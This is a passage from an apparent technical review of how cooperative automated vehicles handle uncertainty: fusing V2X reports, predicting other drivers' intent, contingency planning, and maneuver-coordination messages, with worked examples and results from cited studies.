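An occupancy map can represent this uncertainty, but a single probability per cell is ambiguous because a value of 0.5 could come from conflicting sensor readings or from none at all. *Hyper-V2X* (Jagtap, Sadashivaiah and Festag, 2026) is meant to separate uncertainty due to the model's limited training from uncertainty due to noise in the scene. It generates many slightly different versions of the last part of a neural network and compares their maps. Disagreement between the maps indicates uncertainty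 from limited training. The测measure of scene noise is the entropy of the averaged map, which is highest where the average probability is near 0.5. This does not cleanly separate the two, because disagreement can also raise the entropy. If half the versions give a cell 0 and half give it 1, the entropy is at its maximum even though each version's own prediction has zero entropy.

### Three ways to combine reports

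When two vehicles detect the same object, the ego vehicle has to merge their reports. One simple rule is to keep the more confident report. *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) does this with calibrated confidence scores, in a system where vehicles exchange short text messages. The rule helps when one vehicle has a better view of a real car. But other vehicles can only raise the ego vehicle's score, so if it scores a reflection at 0.9, the result is still 0.9 even when another vehicle with a clear view scores it at 0.1.

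In Bhatt and colleagues' simulations, average perception confidence rose from 0.25 without communication to 0.71 with it. Since the rule cannot lower confidence, that rise is weak evidence of better perception. The driving score, which combines progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, is more informative. It was 48.9% without communication, 52.4% when vehicles broadcast everything without merging their reports, and 78.8% when they merged them.

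For positions, the standard method is an average weighted by the inverse of each variance. Suppose that the ego vehicle places the follower 20 meters back with a standard deviation of 2 meters, while another vehicle's report places it 23 meters back with a standard deviation of 1. The variances P are 4 and 1, and the combined estimate is

1/P = 1/P_A + 1/P_B = 1.25

x = P (x_A/P_A + x_B/P_B) = 0.8 × (5 + 23) = 22.4 meters

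Its standard deviation is √0.8, or 0.9 meters, better than either report. The formula is correct only if the two errors are independent.

Covariance intersection is a more cautious rule for reports that may share errors. It chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and uses

1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

x = P (ω x_A/P_A + (1 − ω) x_B/P_B)

For a single quantity, the variance is smallest when all the weight goes to the more precise report, so the answer here is 23 meters with a standard deviation of 1 meter. Covariance intersection helps more in two dimensions. Suppose one vehicle's error has a standard deviation of 2 meters along the road and 0.5 meters across it, and the other's has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of 0.7 meters in both directions, compared with 0.5 meters if the errors were known to be independent.

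*A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception* (2022) uses covariance intersection to merge the object tracks that vehicles send each other. It also claims that the merged covariance is smaller than the covariance of any estimate before fusion, but this is not true in general. In the one-dimensional example above, the merged error equals that of the better report. In the two-dimensional example, it exceeds the 0.5-meter error that each vehicle has in its better direction.

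### Counting one measurement twice

Suppose a roadside unit measures the follower's position with a standard deviation of 1 meter and sends it to two vehicles, which both relay it to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle treats these as independent measurements, it calculates a variance of 0.5. The estimate has not improved, because both copies contain the same error. The more copies arrive, the more misleading the result:

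| Copies received | Calculated standard deviation | Supposed 95% margin | Actual chance that the margin is wide enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | ±1.96 m | 95% |
| 2 | 0.71 m | ±1.39 m | 83% |
| 4 | 0.50 m | ±0.98 m | 67% |
| 10 | 0.32 m | ±0.62 m | 46% |

Covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of 1 meter for any number of copies. It gives the same result when the reports are independent, which overstates the uncertainty. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), which works through the same case of two estimates with variance 1, therefore argues that measuring the correlation is useful. Labeling each measurement with its origin and time would let the ego vehicle discard exact copies.

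Labels do not catch every shared error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that estimates can also be correlated because they use the same map or because one already incorporates the other. It recommends that vehicles exchange, where possible, the differences between their new measurements and their predictions, since these are closer to independent than finished estimates. It also recommends checking whether actual errors are larger than the calculated covariance implies. This check also matters for covariance intersection, which protects against unknown correlation but not against a sender whose covariance is too small.

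### Errors in position and time

A sender measures objects relative to itself, so its own position error affects everything it reports. Suppose its lidar locates a car 50 meters ahead to within 0.2 meters, and the sender and the ego vehicle each know their own position to within 0.5 meters in each direction. If the sender's heading is off by 1 degree, the car's reported position shifts sideways by another 0.87 meters. If the vehicles' clocks differ by 50 milliseconds and the car is moving at 25 meters per second, its reported position shifts by 1.25 meters along the road. If these errors are treated as independent standard deviations, the ego vehicle should allow for an error of about 1.1 meters across the road and 1.45 along it. Using the sender's figure of 0.2 meters would give the report far too much weight.

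These errors also affect all the objects in a message together. If the sender is 0.5 meters farther forward than its position estimate indicates, every parked car it reports will be out of place by the same amount. The ego vehicle can correct the message by matching several parked cars that both vehicles see and estimating the common shift. Treating each car's error as independent would make the whole scene look more certain than it is.

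Vehicles' errors can also become correlated when the vehicles help each other find their positions. *Weighted Covariance Intersection for Range-based Distributed Cooperative Localization of Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2025) considers vehicles that measure their distances to fixed anchors and to one another. To use its distance to another vehicle, a vehicle also needs that vehicle's estimated position, and any error in that position carries over into its own estimate. The correlation then spreads to estimates of speed, orientation and sensor bias. The proposed method uses distances to anchors in the ordinary way and applies covariance intersection to distances between vehicles.

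### Experiments on shared perception

Most recent systems exchange the intermediate output of a neural network, arranged as a map seen from above, rather than bounding boxes or raw sensor data. The receiver must then decide how much weight to give each sender in each part of the map. Many systems base the weights on confidence scores. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *UECP* that this can let a false detection with a high score dominate the result, while several weak but consistent signs of a real object are lost.

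Their alternative is to train part of the network to predict how sparse the lidar returns are in each cell, and to give more weight to the vehicle with denser returns. They tested it on real recordings from DAIR-V2X, which combines data from vehicles and roadside sensors, and V2V4Real, which combines data from vehicles only. They measured average precision, which rewards finding objects without false alarms, and counted a detection as correct only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. The method scored 61.1% on DAIR-V2X and 38.9% on V2V4Real, compared with 41.3% and 27.7% without cooperation. Two of the nine earlier cooperative methods they compared did worse on V2V4Real than a vehicle on its own.

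Part of the gain came from other changes to the network. With the rest of the design fixed, the DAIR-V2X score was 55.9% with no guidance on weighting, 56.5% with confidence scores and 61.1% with lidar density. The method also kept its lead when Yang and colleagues added position errors of up to 1 meter and delays of up to half a second. However, lidar density measures sensor coverage, and the experiments tested detection, not whether density values correspond to probabilities of error.

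Jagtap and colleagues tested their method's probabilities on simulated camera images from the OPV2V dataset. Their map matched the real outlines of vehicles with an overlap of 61.4%, compared with 37.7% without cooperation. Its calibration error was 0.0140, compared with 0.0168 for the best version of a common alternative, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. But the alternative's probabilities were more accurate overall, with a Brier score (the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes) of 0.142 compared with 0.162. Compressing the shared data from 524 to 8 kilobytes reduced the overlap by only two points and barely changed calibration.

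### Which uncertainty is worth resolving

Chen and colleagues argue that a vehicle should devote effort only to uncertainty that could change its plan. In the merge, a follower's speed of 23 meters per second would have left a gap of 22.5 meters behind the ego vehicle, and a speed of 25 would have left 12.5. If the planner requires a gap of at least 10 meters, it merges in both cases, so a better speed reading would not change its decision. If it requires 15 meters, it merges only at the lower speed.

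To apply this, Chen and colleagues start from a cautious version of the scene and calculate the cost J of the best plan for it, which reflects deviation from the intended route and harsh control. They then shift the obstacles at random, within the uncertainty of their positions, and plan again for each version. The expected planning gain is the average of

(J_cautious − J_version) / J_cautious

The vehicle asks a larger model in the cloud for help only if this gain outweighs the cost and delay of asking and the answer can arrive before the vehicle reaches the obstacle. In a simulated test with four unfamiliar objects, it finished in 22.4 seconds with two requests, while a vehicle that asked every five seconds took 24.1 seconds and made four requests. In a crossroads test, a well-timed request let the vehicle overtake a slow truck and finish in 17.3 seconds instead of 23.4. In a slower test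 with one unfamiliar object, however, the vehicle on the fixed schedule finished sooner, in 44.0 seconds compared with 44.9.

The principle is sound, but this formula can undervalue information that the situation is worse than assumed. Suppose the cautious plan has a cost of 10, and better information would show with equal probability that the best plan has a cost of 6 or 14. The formula gives gains of 0.4 and −0.4, which average to zero, even though the information could change the plan in both cases. A standard value-of-information calculation instead measures how much worse the current plan would do in each version of the scene than the best plan for that version. This difference is never negative. Starting from a cautious scene makes surprises that raise the cost less common, but does not rule them out.

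The method also moves only obstacles that the detector has already found. A missed motorcycle appears in none of the versions, so it adds nothing to the expected gain, and the formula can't be used to decide how hard to look for it. Choosing which data to request by location avoids some of this problem. In Bhatt and colleagues' system, the ego vehicle requests details only from vehicles within 50 meters that are heading toward the place where it plans to go, regardless of what it has detected there. This cut the data sent from 89 to 33 kilobytes per run, and the driving score rose slightly, from 78.8% to 80.3%.

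## How uncertainty about what other drivers will do is represented

Other drivers' next actions remain uncertain even with a perfect list of nearby objects. In the merge, the follower may slow down to make room, hold its speed or change lanes. Over four or five seconds, these maneuvers usually lead to positions that differ by more than any error in measuring where the car is now.

### A probability for each maneuver

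A common representation gives each possible maneuver a probability and its own spread of trajectories. Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty*, call these maneuvers "modes" and draw the spread as an ellipse around each predicted position.

Suppose the follower is equally likely to hold its speed or to drive 2 meters per second slower. After five seconds, its expected positions under the two maneuvers are 10 meters apart. If the standard deviation within each maneuver is 1.5 meters, nearly all the probability lies in two separate stretches of road. A single bell curve fitted to both would have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 5²) = 5.2 meters and would peak halfway between them, where the follower is very unlikely to be.

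Entropy measures how undecided such a prediction is. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, calculate it for each human-driven vehicle as

H = −Σ p log p

and give nearby vehicles more weight. With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction, 0.50 for 80–20 and 0 for certainty. Low entropy does not make a prediction right. A predictor that gives a 99% chance of staying in lane and 1% of changing has an entropy of only 0.06, even if a third of drivers in that situation change lanes.

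### Updating the probabilities

New observations change these probabilities through Bayes' rule. Suppose the ego vehicle starts with a probability of 0.5 that the follower will yield. Drivers who are yielding brake visibly in 80% of observations, and drivers who are not yielding do so in 20%. If the follower brakes, the probability that it is yielding becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

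A second, independent observation of braking raises it to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

Each observation multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1 and then 16:1, but this is valid only if the observations are independent. Two radar readings a tenth of a second apart mostly record the same press of the pedal, so a planner that treated ten such readings as independent would wrongly put the odds above a million to one.

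The likelihoods also depend on the situation. If the leader is braking, a follower that does not intend to yield will probably brake too. If such a follower has a 70% chance of braking instead of 20%, seeing it brake once raises the probability of yielding only from 0.5 to 0.53. Drivers also change their minds. With a 10% chance of a switch between observations, the probability of yielding falls from 0.8 to 0.74 before the second observation, which then raises it to 0.92 instead of 0.94.

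The planner may treat the intent as settled once its probability passes a threshold. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give 0.95 as an example and warn that the result depends on calibration. In the merge, three observations of braking would give a probability of 0.985, which passes this threshold. But if the true likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the same observations justify a probability of only 0.77.

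### Five kinds of prediction

| Method | Inputs | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting multiple-model filter | Measured positions and speeds, and a motion model for each maneuver | A probability and trajectory for each maneuver | The driver does something that none of the models describes |
| Learned multi-outcome predictor | Past movements and a map | Several trajectories with probabilities | Overconfidence in unfamiliar places or rare situations |
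| Partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) | Current beliefs, costs, and models of behavior and sensors | An ego action for each possible belief | Too many futures to search in time |
| Game-theoretic model | Goals and constraints that each driver may have | Trajectories that are best responses to one another | The driver has other goals or expects a different outcome |
| Set of possible motions | Current position and speed, and physical or legal limits | Every place the vehicle could reach | The set fills the road, or the driver breaks an assumed rule |

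A Kalman filter predicts an object's next position and speed, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. An interacting multiple-model filter runs one Kalman filter for each possible maneuver and raises the probability of the maneuvers whose predictions best fit the measurements. It also accounts for the chance that a driver switches maneuvers. *Interaction-Aware Motion Prediction For Autonomous Driving* (Lefkopoulos, Menner and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method to interacting vehicles that do not communicate.

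*Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Modal Obstacle Uncertainty Predictions* (Zhou, Olofsson and Frisk, 2022) uses a prediction model with seven maneuvers. The model ranks the cars by priority and predicts that each will avoid those ranked above it. The ranking includes only cars with priority over the ego vehicle, so the predicted cars react to one another but not to the ego vehicle.

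Learned predictors learn possible maneuvers from recorded traffic instead of using a fixed list. The predictor in *CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) produces six possible trajectories. On Argoverse 2, a collection of driving recordings from US cities, it used five seconds of movement to predict the next six seconds. The best of the six trajectories ended an average of 1.2 meters from the true position, but in 12% of cases none ended within 2 meters of it.

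The probabilities assigned to the six trajectories were less informative. Argoverse 2 adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability given to the best trajectory. The penalty averaged 0.62, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that gives all six the same probability. This may be partly because several trajectories represented the same maneuver and split its probability.

Such predictors can also fail where traffic differs from their training data. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a model trained on British traffic, which drives on the left, and then used to predict Dutch traffic. They add that ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their probabilities may not show that a prediction is unreliable.

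A POMDP treats intent as a hidden part of the situation and searches for the ego vehicle's best action given its current beliefs. Because the search includes what the vehicle would observe next, it can choose a small move that prompts the follower to reveal its intent. But the computation grows quickly with each step the search looks ahead. With five possible actions and three possible observations at each step, there are 15 branches after one step and about 760,000 after five. Zhou and Alonso-Mora limit the computation by using a POMDP only to predict other vehicles' speeds and planning the ego vehicle's trajectory with MPC.

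Game-theoretic models assume that each driver minimizes some quantity, such as delay plus discomfort, given what the others do. The solution is an equilibrium, in which no driver can do better by changing only their own trajectory. A situation may have more than one equilibrium, as the Austin standoff may have, and two vehicles can still block each other if their planners pick different ones.

A set of possible motions needs no probabilities, but it grows quickly. Suppose the follower is driving at 25 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². Its possible positions cover 22 meters of road after two seconds and 85 meters after four. Assuming that it obeys a speed limit of 30 m/s shortens the four-second range by 8 meters, but the set then excludes the motion of a speeding driver.

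### Predictions that depend on the plan

Prediction and planning are hard to separate because other drivers react to the ego vehicle. Suppose a follower yields 20% of the time if the ego vehicle hangs back and 70% of the time if it signals and pulls level with the gap. A predictor trained on vehicles that hang back will estimate a 20% chance of yielding. The planner then makes the ego vehicle hang back, few drivers yield, and the new data appear to confirm the prediction.

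Planning for the worst case makes this caution permanent. A car in the middle of the 40-meter gap has 17.5 meters behind it, which the follower could cover in 3.4 seconds by accelerating at 3 m/s². A planner that looks four seconds ahead and rules out every possible collision would reject the gap, although almost no driver would accelerate like that. Cooke and colleagues describe the same problem in a car that skips every highway exit on the way to the airport because it keeps a large distance from other vehicles.

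The opposite mistake is to count on the other driver's reaction. A planner may calculate that the follower's best response to a merge is to brake, and then treat the braking as certain. Nearly any gap then looks safe, even one in front of a driver who is looking at a phone and may not brake. Cheng and colleagues illustrate a similar error with an automated vehicle that assumes a human driver will stay in lane and collides when the driver changes lanes.

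Modeling how other drivers might react, without assuming a particular reaction, can help an automated vehicle plan. In *Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles via Estimated HMMs*, Heiker simulated an intersection where an automated vehicle had to pass or yield. A controller that modeled how human drivers would respond found a plan that met all its constraints in 93% of simulations, compared with 77% for controllers that ignored interaction. These figures measure how often a plan existed under the controller's own model, not how often it would be safe with real drivers.

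Some tests cannot reveal either mistake. In Huang and colleagues' driving simulations, the other vehicles replayed recorded movements. A driver who braked for someone in the recording brakes at the same moment in the simulation, whatever the ego vehicle does. A planner that wrongly expects others to yield could therefore do well in these simulations.

### When the plan undermines a guarantee

Other road users' reactions to the car also weaken the guarantee of conformal prediction, which holds only if new errors are exchangeable with old ones. For example, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* that recordings of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car do not represent how they behave when the car accelerates. The safety margin determines the car's plan, the plan changes how people walk, and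 their new behavior may require a different margin.

Their repair changes the plan in stages:

1. Start with a margin that is known to be safe for the first plan, such as 2 meters around the pedestrian's predicted path.
2. Carry out the plan many times, record the prediction errors and calculate the margin that this plan needed. Suppose it is 1.2 meters.
3. Limit how far the next plan can shift the pedestrian's path. If the car's acceleration changes by at most 0.5 m/s², and each 1 m/s² shifts the path by at most 0.6 meters, the shift is at most 0.3 meters.
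4. Add this to the margin, plan again with 1.5 meters, and repeat.

Step 3 is the weak point because it assumes that a small change in the car's motion causes only a small change in the other person's. That is reasonable for walking speed, but less so for the decision to go or wait. A driver who pulls out whenever a gap looks longer than 30 meters may go at 30.1 meters and wait at 29.9. A limit that covered both outcomes could be so wide that the planner would again have to plan for the worst case.

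*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes other repairs that offer weaker guarantees. One method recalibrates repeatedly and, under certain conditions, settles on a stable result, but it does not guarantee coverage after each update. Another adjusts its margins while driving and controls only the long-run average error rate, so failures can still cluster in one kind of situation. Repeated recalibration may still be useful in practice. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, reports success rates up to 9.6% better than those of other conformal methods.

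### Keeping both options open

A planner can handle uncertainty about another driver's intent in three main ways. It can plan for the most likely intent, plan for the worst case, or use contingency planning, which starts with movements that suit every likely intent and commits later.

Suppose the probability that the follower will yield is 0.8. Merging at once costs nothing if it yields, but requires a dangerous emergency maneuver if it does not. Slowing down to merge behind the follower costs the same delay in either case. The contingency plan is to move level with the gap while keeping enough room to drop back. With invented costs, the comparison is:

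| Plan | Cost if the follower yields | Cost if it does not | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest intent: merge now | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Worst case: merge behind | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Contingency: line up, then decide | 2 | 13 | 4.2 |

With these costs, the contingency plan has the lowest average cost when the probability of yielding is between about 27% and 98%. After three observations of braking, the probability is 98.5%, and merging at once becomes slightly better.

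Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, combine this idea with game theory. For each possible intent θ, with probability b(θ), the planner finds an ego trajectory z_θ and the other person's response to it, y_θ. It minimizes the average cost

Σ b(θ) J(z_θ, y_θ)

while requiring every z_θ to use the same controls until a branching time t_b. Each trajectory must also be safe if its own intent turns out to be the true one.

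The main example is a car approaching a jaywalker who may continue across the road or turn back. If t_b is at the very start, the car has a separate plan for each intent and must pick one immediately. If both intents are equally likely, it has a 50% chance of picking a collision course. If t_b is at the end of the horizon, one plan has to suit both intents, and the car brakes hard because either side of the road may be blocked. With t_b in between, the car inches forward and prepares to pass on whichever side becomes free.

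The branching time, t_b, must also be predicted. Peters and colleagues simplify by assuming that the uncertainty disappears completely at t_b. In the merge, if independent observations arrive every half second and the follower keeps braking, the ego vehicle passes the 0.95 threshold after 1.5 seconds, just before the 1.8-second limit for stopping comfortably on the ramp. With likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, it would need eight observations, or four seconds, and would lose the option of stopping comfortably before it knew whether it needed to stop.

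Contingency plans also cover only the futures that the predictor supplies. Huang and colleagues require the shared first segment to be safe for all six predicted outcomes, but this offers no protection from a maneuver outside those six. *CoPlanner* (2025) generates many futures with a learned model and weights them equally when scoring a plan. If one future in 20 ends in a collision, the score includes only a twentieth of the collision penalty, so the penalty has to be very large to rule the plan out.

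A planner can also branch on how the other driver reacts. *Interactive Multi-Modal Motion Planning With Branch Model Predictive Control* builds its tree from a limited set of rules for how the other driver may respond. The number of branches rises steeply with the number of cars, since three cars with seven maneuvers each have 343 combinations. Zhou and colleagues chose not to branch for this reason, although they found that branching was less cautious when one maneuver was very unlikely.

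### Tests in simulation

Zhou and colleagues' planner instead computes one trajectory that avoids an enlarged area around each car. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the size of this area, and lower values are more cautious. They tested the planner on a simulated three-lane highway, where one car braked and the car behind it swerved into the ego vehicle's path. Across 300 runs with random variations, they compared how close the two vehicles' centers came under this planner and under ordinary MPC, which treated its predictions as exact.

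The distance was larger in every run, by an average of 2.21 meters at a setting of 0.1 and 0.43 meters at 0.4. Planning took about 0.18 seconds per step instead of 0.10, within the 0.32 seconds available. This is good evidence that allowing for several maneuvers leaves more room, but it comes from one scenario. The swerving car also followed one of the planner's seven motion models, with random variation, so the test did not include a maneuver outside those seven.

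A newer test suggests that the timing of branches matters. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to pass two people, one after the other, each with two possible intents. Their method lets the plan branch once for each person, while the older method waits for a single time when both intents will be clear.

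In 100 pairs of runs, the robot passed both people safely and in time in 94% of cases with several branching times and 66% with one. Average solving time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per step. Some remaining failures were overcautious stops, and others were safety violations that occurred when the solver had not converged. Both methods succeeded in 62 pairs, so the method with one branching time succeeded in four of the six runs where the method with several failed.

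The simulated people reacted to the robot, an advantage over replayed recordings. But each pursued one of the goals the planner was considering, so the planner's options always included the true intent. Each simulation step represented only 0.2 seconds, less than half the average solving time. In a highway test with four other vehicles and 16 combinations of intents, solving typically took 2.14 seconds, during which a car at 25 meters per second travels more than 50 meters.

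*Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements over standard model predictive control (MPC) in hardware experiments and simulation, but leaves uncertainty about other agents' goals and dynamics to future work.

### Several vehicles and one uncertain driver

Cooperating vehicles still have to predict what the human drivers around them will do. *UCLF* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier attempt to combine cooperation with prediction in a lane-change framework. It ranks connected vehicles by how urgently they need to change lanes, then uses a POMDP to plan for one at a time. For three vehicles with five possible actions each, this means comparing 15 options at every step instead of the 125 combinations that joint planning would require. The drawback is that a vehicle late in the order has to work around earlier plans,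 even if a small change to one of them would save more time overall.

Mao and colleagues report that total travel time with their framework was up to 28.7% lower on average than with their baseline. They also tried the framework on several automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carts common in warehouses. The shorter travel time supports the case for coordination, but it does not show how often the vehicles misjudged a human driver.

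Vehicles that plan together can count one observation of the follower twice, as they can with position reports. For example, two vehicles may see the follower brake once, and each may raise its estimate of the probability that the follower will yield from 0.5 to 0.8. Combining the two estimates as independent evidence gives 0.94, although both come from the same event.

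## How vehicles share plans and agree on maneuvers

An automated follower can remove much of the uncertainty about its next move by broadcasting its planned trajectory. The ego vehicle can then request a change to that plan. Both steps need message formats that work across all makes of vehicle, and standards bodies in the United States and Europe have been writing separate ones.

### The American and European messages

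SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), known as J3186, defines the American messages and the steps for exchanging them. These messages carry more information than the basic safety messages in which a vehicle reports its current position and speed.

The European counterpart is the maneuver coordination message of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Its specification, TS 103 561, was still a draft in mid-2026. In January, Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu (2026) called it "ongoing" in *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*. In June, *When Cooperation Should End* (2026) cited version 0.0.9, a draft from January 2025.

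The fullest public account of the European design is ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024). It uses two trajectories. The planned trajectory is the one a vehicle currently intends to drive. The desired trajectory is one it would prefer but cannot drive, because a vehicle with right of way is using the space. Four rules connect them:

1. A vehicle starts the process by broadcasting its intent and its planned trajectory.
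2. Planned trajectories must not conflict. A conflict might mean that two vehicles would come within half a second of colliding.
3. If they do conflict, the vehicle without right of way must change its plan. It may also broadcast a desired trajectory as a request for help, and the other vehicle may make room if it finds the cost acceptable.
4. If the conflict persists, every vehicle involved switches to a fallback, usually slowing down.

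The fourth rule applies when one vehicle detects a conflict and another does not. For example, a margin of less than one second might be enough for a merging car but too small for the car already on the highway.

Plans are useful only while they are current, but constant updates would crowd the radio channel. One proposed compromise is to send a new plan when it differs from the last one sent by more than a set threshold, or when a second has passed. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 meters at any point. If a vehicle decides to drive half a meter per second slower, its new five-second plan ends 2.5 meters short of the old one, so it sends an update.

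### One lane change, message by message

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations*, turned the American framework into a state machine, a list of the states a vehicle can be in and the events that move it between them. Suppose the ego vehicle is on a highway behind a slow truck and wants to move left, but a follower in the left lane is too close. The exchange goes as follows:

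1. **Awareness.** Both vehicles broadcast their planned trajectories. The ego vehicle calculates that changing lanes would help within five seconds, and that it could do so if the follower braked at 2 m/s² for one second and then held its new speed. After five seconds, this would put the follower 9 meters farther back than its current plan.
2. **Request.** The ego vehicle sends a request every 100 milliseconds, including the time it started asking and the time it expects to finish. If no acceptance arrives within one second, it gives up.
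3. **Response.** To decline, the follower sends its ordinary planned trajectory within 100 milliseconds. To accept, it sends a response every 100 milliseconds until it receives a confirmation or the same one-second limit expires.
4. **Confirmation and execution.** The ego vehicle sends confirmations every 100 milliseconds. On receiving one, the follower starts to make room. ETSI's version has the ego vehicle check with its own sensors that the gap has opened before it moves over.
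5. **Completion or abort.** Once it has changed lanes, the ego vehicle goes back to broadcasting ordinary plans, which tells the follower that the maneuver is over. Otherwise, both vehicles abort three seconds after the expected finish, which can be up to eight seconds after the first request.

The two vehicles can lose track of each other's state. If no confirmation reaches the follower, it gives up after a second, while the ego vehicle still expects a gap. The proposed fix is for each vehicle to send its next message promptly and to leave the maneuver as soon as it receives any message that is not part of that maneuver. In a newer version, *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026), the follower also sends a status message every 100 milliseconds during execution to show the ego vehicle that it is still cooperating.

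The original design also gave vehicles no way to cancel a maneuver early. If a third car made the lane change impossible, the follower could keep holding the unused gap open until time ran out. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues therefore proposed a cancellation message.

### Where coordination breaks down

They tested the original state machine on a simulated highway 5 kilometers long, with three lanes in each direction. Cars made up 80% of traffic and trucks 20%, with average preferred speeds of 120 and 80 km/h. Attempts to coordinate a lane change ended as follows:

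| Vehicles per km per lane | Succeeded | Partner busy with another maneuver | Messages lost | Agreed but not carried out as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.3% | 9.2% | 0.05% | 28.4% |
| 15 | 54.8% | 8.3% | 0.06% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 43.1% | 14.1% | 0.08% | 42.7% |
| 25 | 27.0% | 24.9% | 0.08% | 48.0% |

Radio failures hardly mattered under these conditions. The "busy" figures are somewhat inflated, because a vehicle that found its partner busy could ask again at once and add another failure to the count. If busy vehicles broadcast the time they expected to be free, others could wait until then to ask.

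The larger problem was that vehicles could not carry out the maneuvers they had agreed on. Usually the ego vehicle did not change lanes in time because nearby vehicles had braked or changed lanes in ways it had not predicted.

### The intent-sharing experiment

Better knowledge of other vehicles' plans should reduce such failures. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) measured the reduction on the same kind of simulated six-lane highway. In the baseline, the ego vehicle assumed that its nearest neighbors would hold their current speeds. In the intent-sharing version, it used calculated trajectories for the vehicles immediately behind it and for all vehicles up to 500 meters ahead. Both versions used the same negotiation process. They repeated the test with a stationary vehicle blocking the right lane.

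| Scenario | Vehicles per km per lane | Success, constant speed | Success, intent sharing | Failures per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 15 | 57.3% | 85.2% | 3.1 → 0.7 |
| Clear road | 25 | 41.0% | 79.1% | 5.2 → 1.6 |
| Blocked lane | 15 | 55.3% | 84.6% | 3.6 → 1.0 |
| Blocked lane | 25 | 47.3% | 78.9% | 5.0 → 1.6 |

The 41.0% success rate does not match the paper's own counts. For that case, it lists 5.1 successes and 5.2 failures per vehicle per hour, which gives 49.5%. The improvement is large either way, but it may be closer to 30 percentage points than 38.

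Much of the improvement came from not starting maneuvers that would fail. On the clear road at the lower density, successful lane changes rose only from 4.1 to 4.4 per vehicle per hour, while attempts fell from 7.2 to 5.1. Avoiding failed attempts is still useful because each one can make a following vehicle slow down unnecessarily. At the higher density, successes rose more, from 5.1 to 6.2.

Almost all the failures happened during execution rather than negotiation, partly because the setup did not allow a new coordination within 500 meters of one already under way. That rule eliminated the problem of busy partners, which had accounted for a quarter of all outcomes in the densest traffic of the earlier simulation.

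The intent-sharing results are also close to an upper bound, because the simulation calculated the other vehicles' plans with the same models that moved them. The ego vehicle therefore had nearly exact plans, rather than plans that other vehicles had worked out from imperfect sensors and sent up to a second earlier. Most of the remaining failures began with braking or lane changes more than 500 meters ahead.

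A real system would fall short of this, partly because not every vehicle could share its plan. At 25 vehicles per kilometer per lane, the three lanes hold about 38 vehicles over the next 500 meters. If one in ten can share its plan, the ego vehicle receives about four plans and has to predict the rest. The baseline was also weak. It considered fewer vehicles and predicted them more crudely, so the experiment does not separate the value of looking farther ahead from the value of knowing intent. A learned predictor that watched the same 500 meters might close part of the gap without any messages. The experiment counted a lane change as a success if it took place as intended, and it did not measure collisions.

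### A cut-in on a proving ground

Real cars have carried out a similar negotiation. Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu used a prototype with a level 3 highway pilot, which drives the car on highways but can ask a human to take over. A neighboring car sent a maneuver coordination message announcing a planned cut-in. The prototype slowed to open a gap, the two cars exchanged further messages to coordinate timing and trajectories, and the other car merged. Both cars also broadcast their positions, speeds and headings.

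The tests show that the draft European messages can work with an automated driving system in real time. The paper also concludes that the system improves traffic flow, but a maneuver between two cars on a closed track is weaker evidence for that. In traffic, opening the gap would slow the vehicles behind, and a third driver might move into it.

### What a shared plan commits its sender to

A vehicle is not committed to the planned trajectory it broadcasts. In ETSI's basic design, a following vehicle that receives another vehicle's desired trajectory accepts it by changing its own plan to make room and broadcasting the new plan. It sends no explicit acceptance, so its agreement is not binding either.

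Inferring agreement from a change of plan can create false agreements. Suppose the follower slows because its leader is braking, just after the ego vehicle asks for room. The follower's new plan no longer conflicts with the lane change, so the ego vehicle treats the request as granted. But the follower never agreed to keep the gap open, and it closes the gap when the leader speeds up again. ETSI lists explicit acceptance and refusal as an extension. In the state machine, each response also identifies both vehicles and the maneuver, so the ego vehicle cannot mistake a coincidental change of speed for acceptance.

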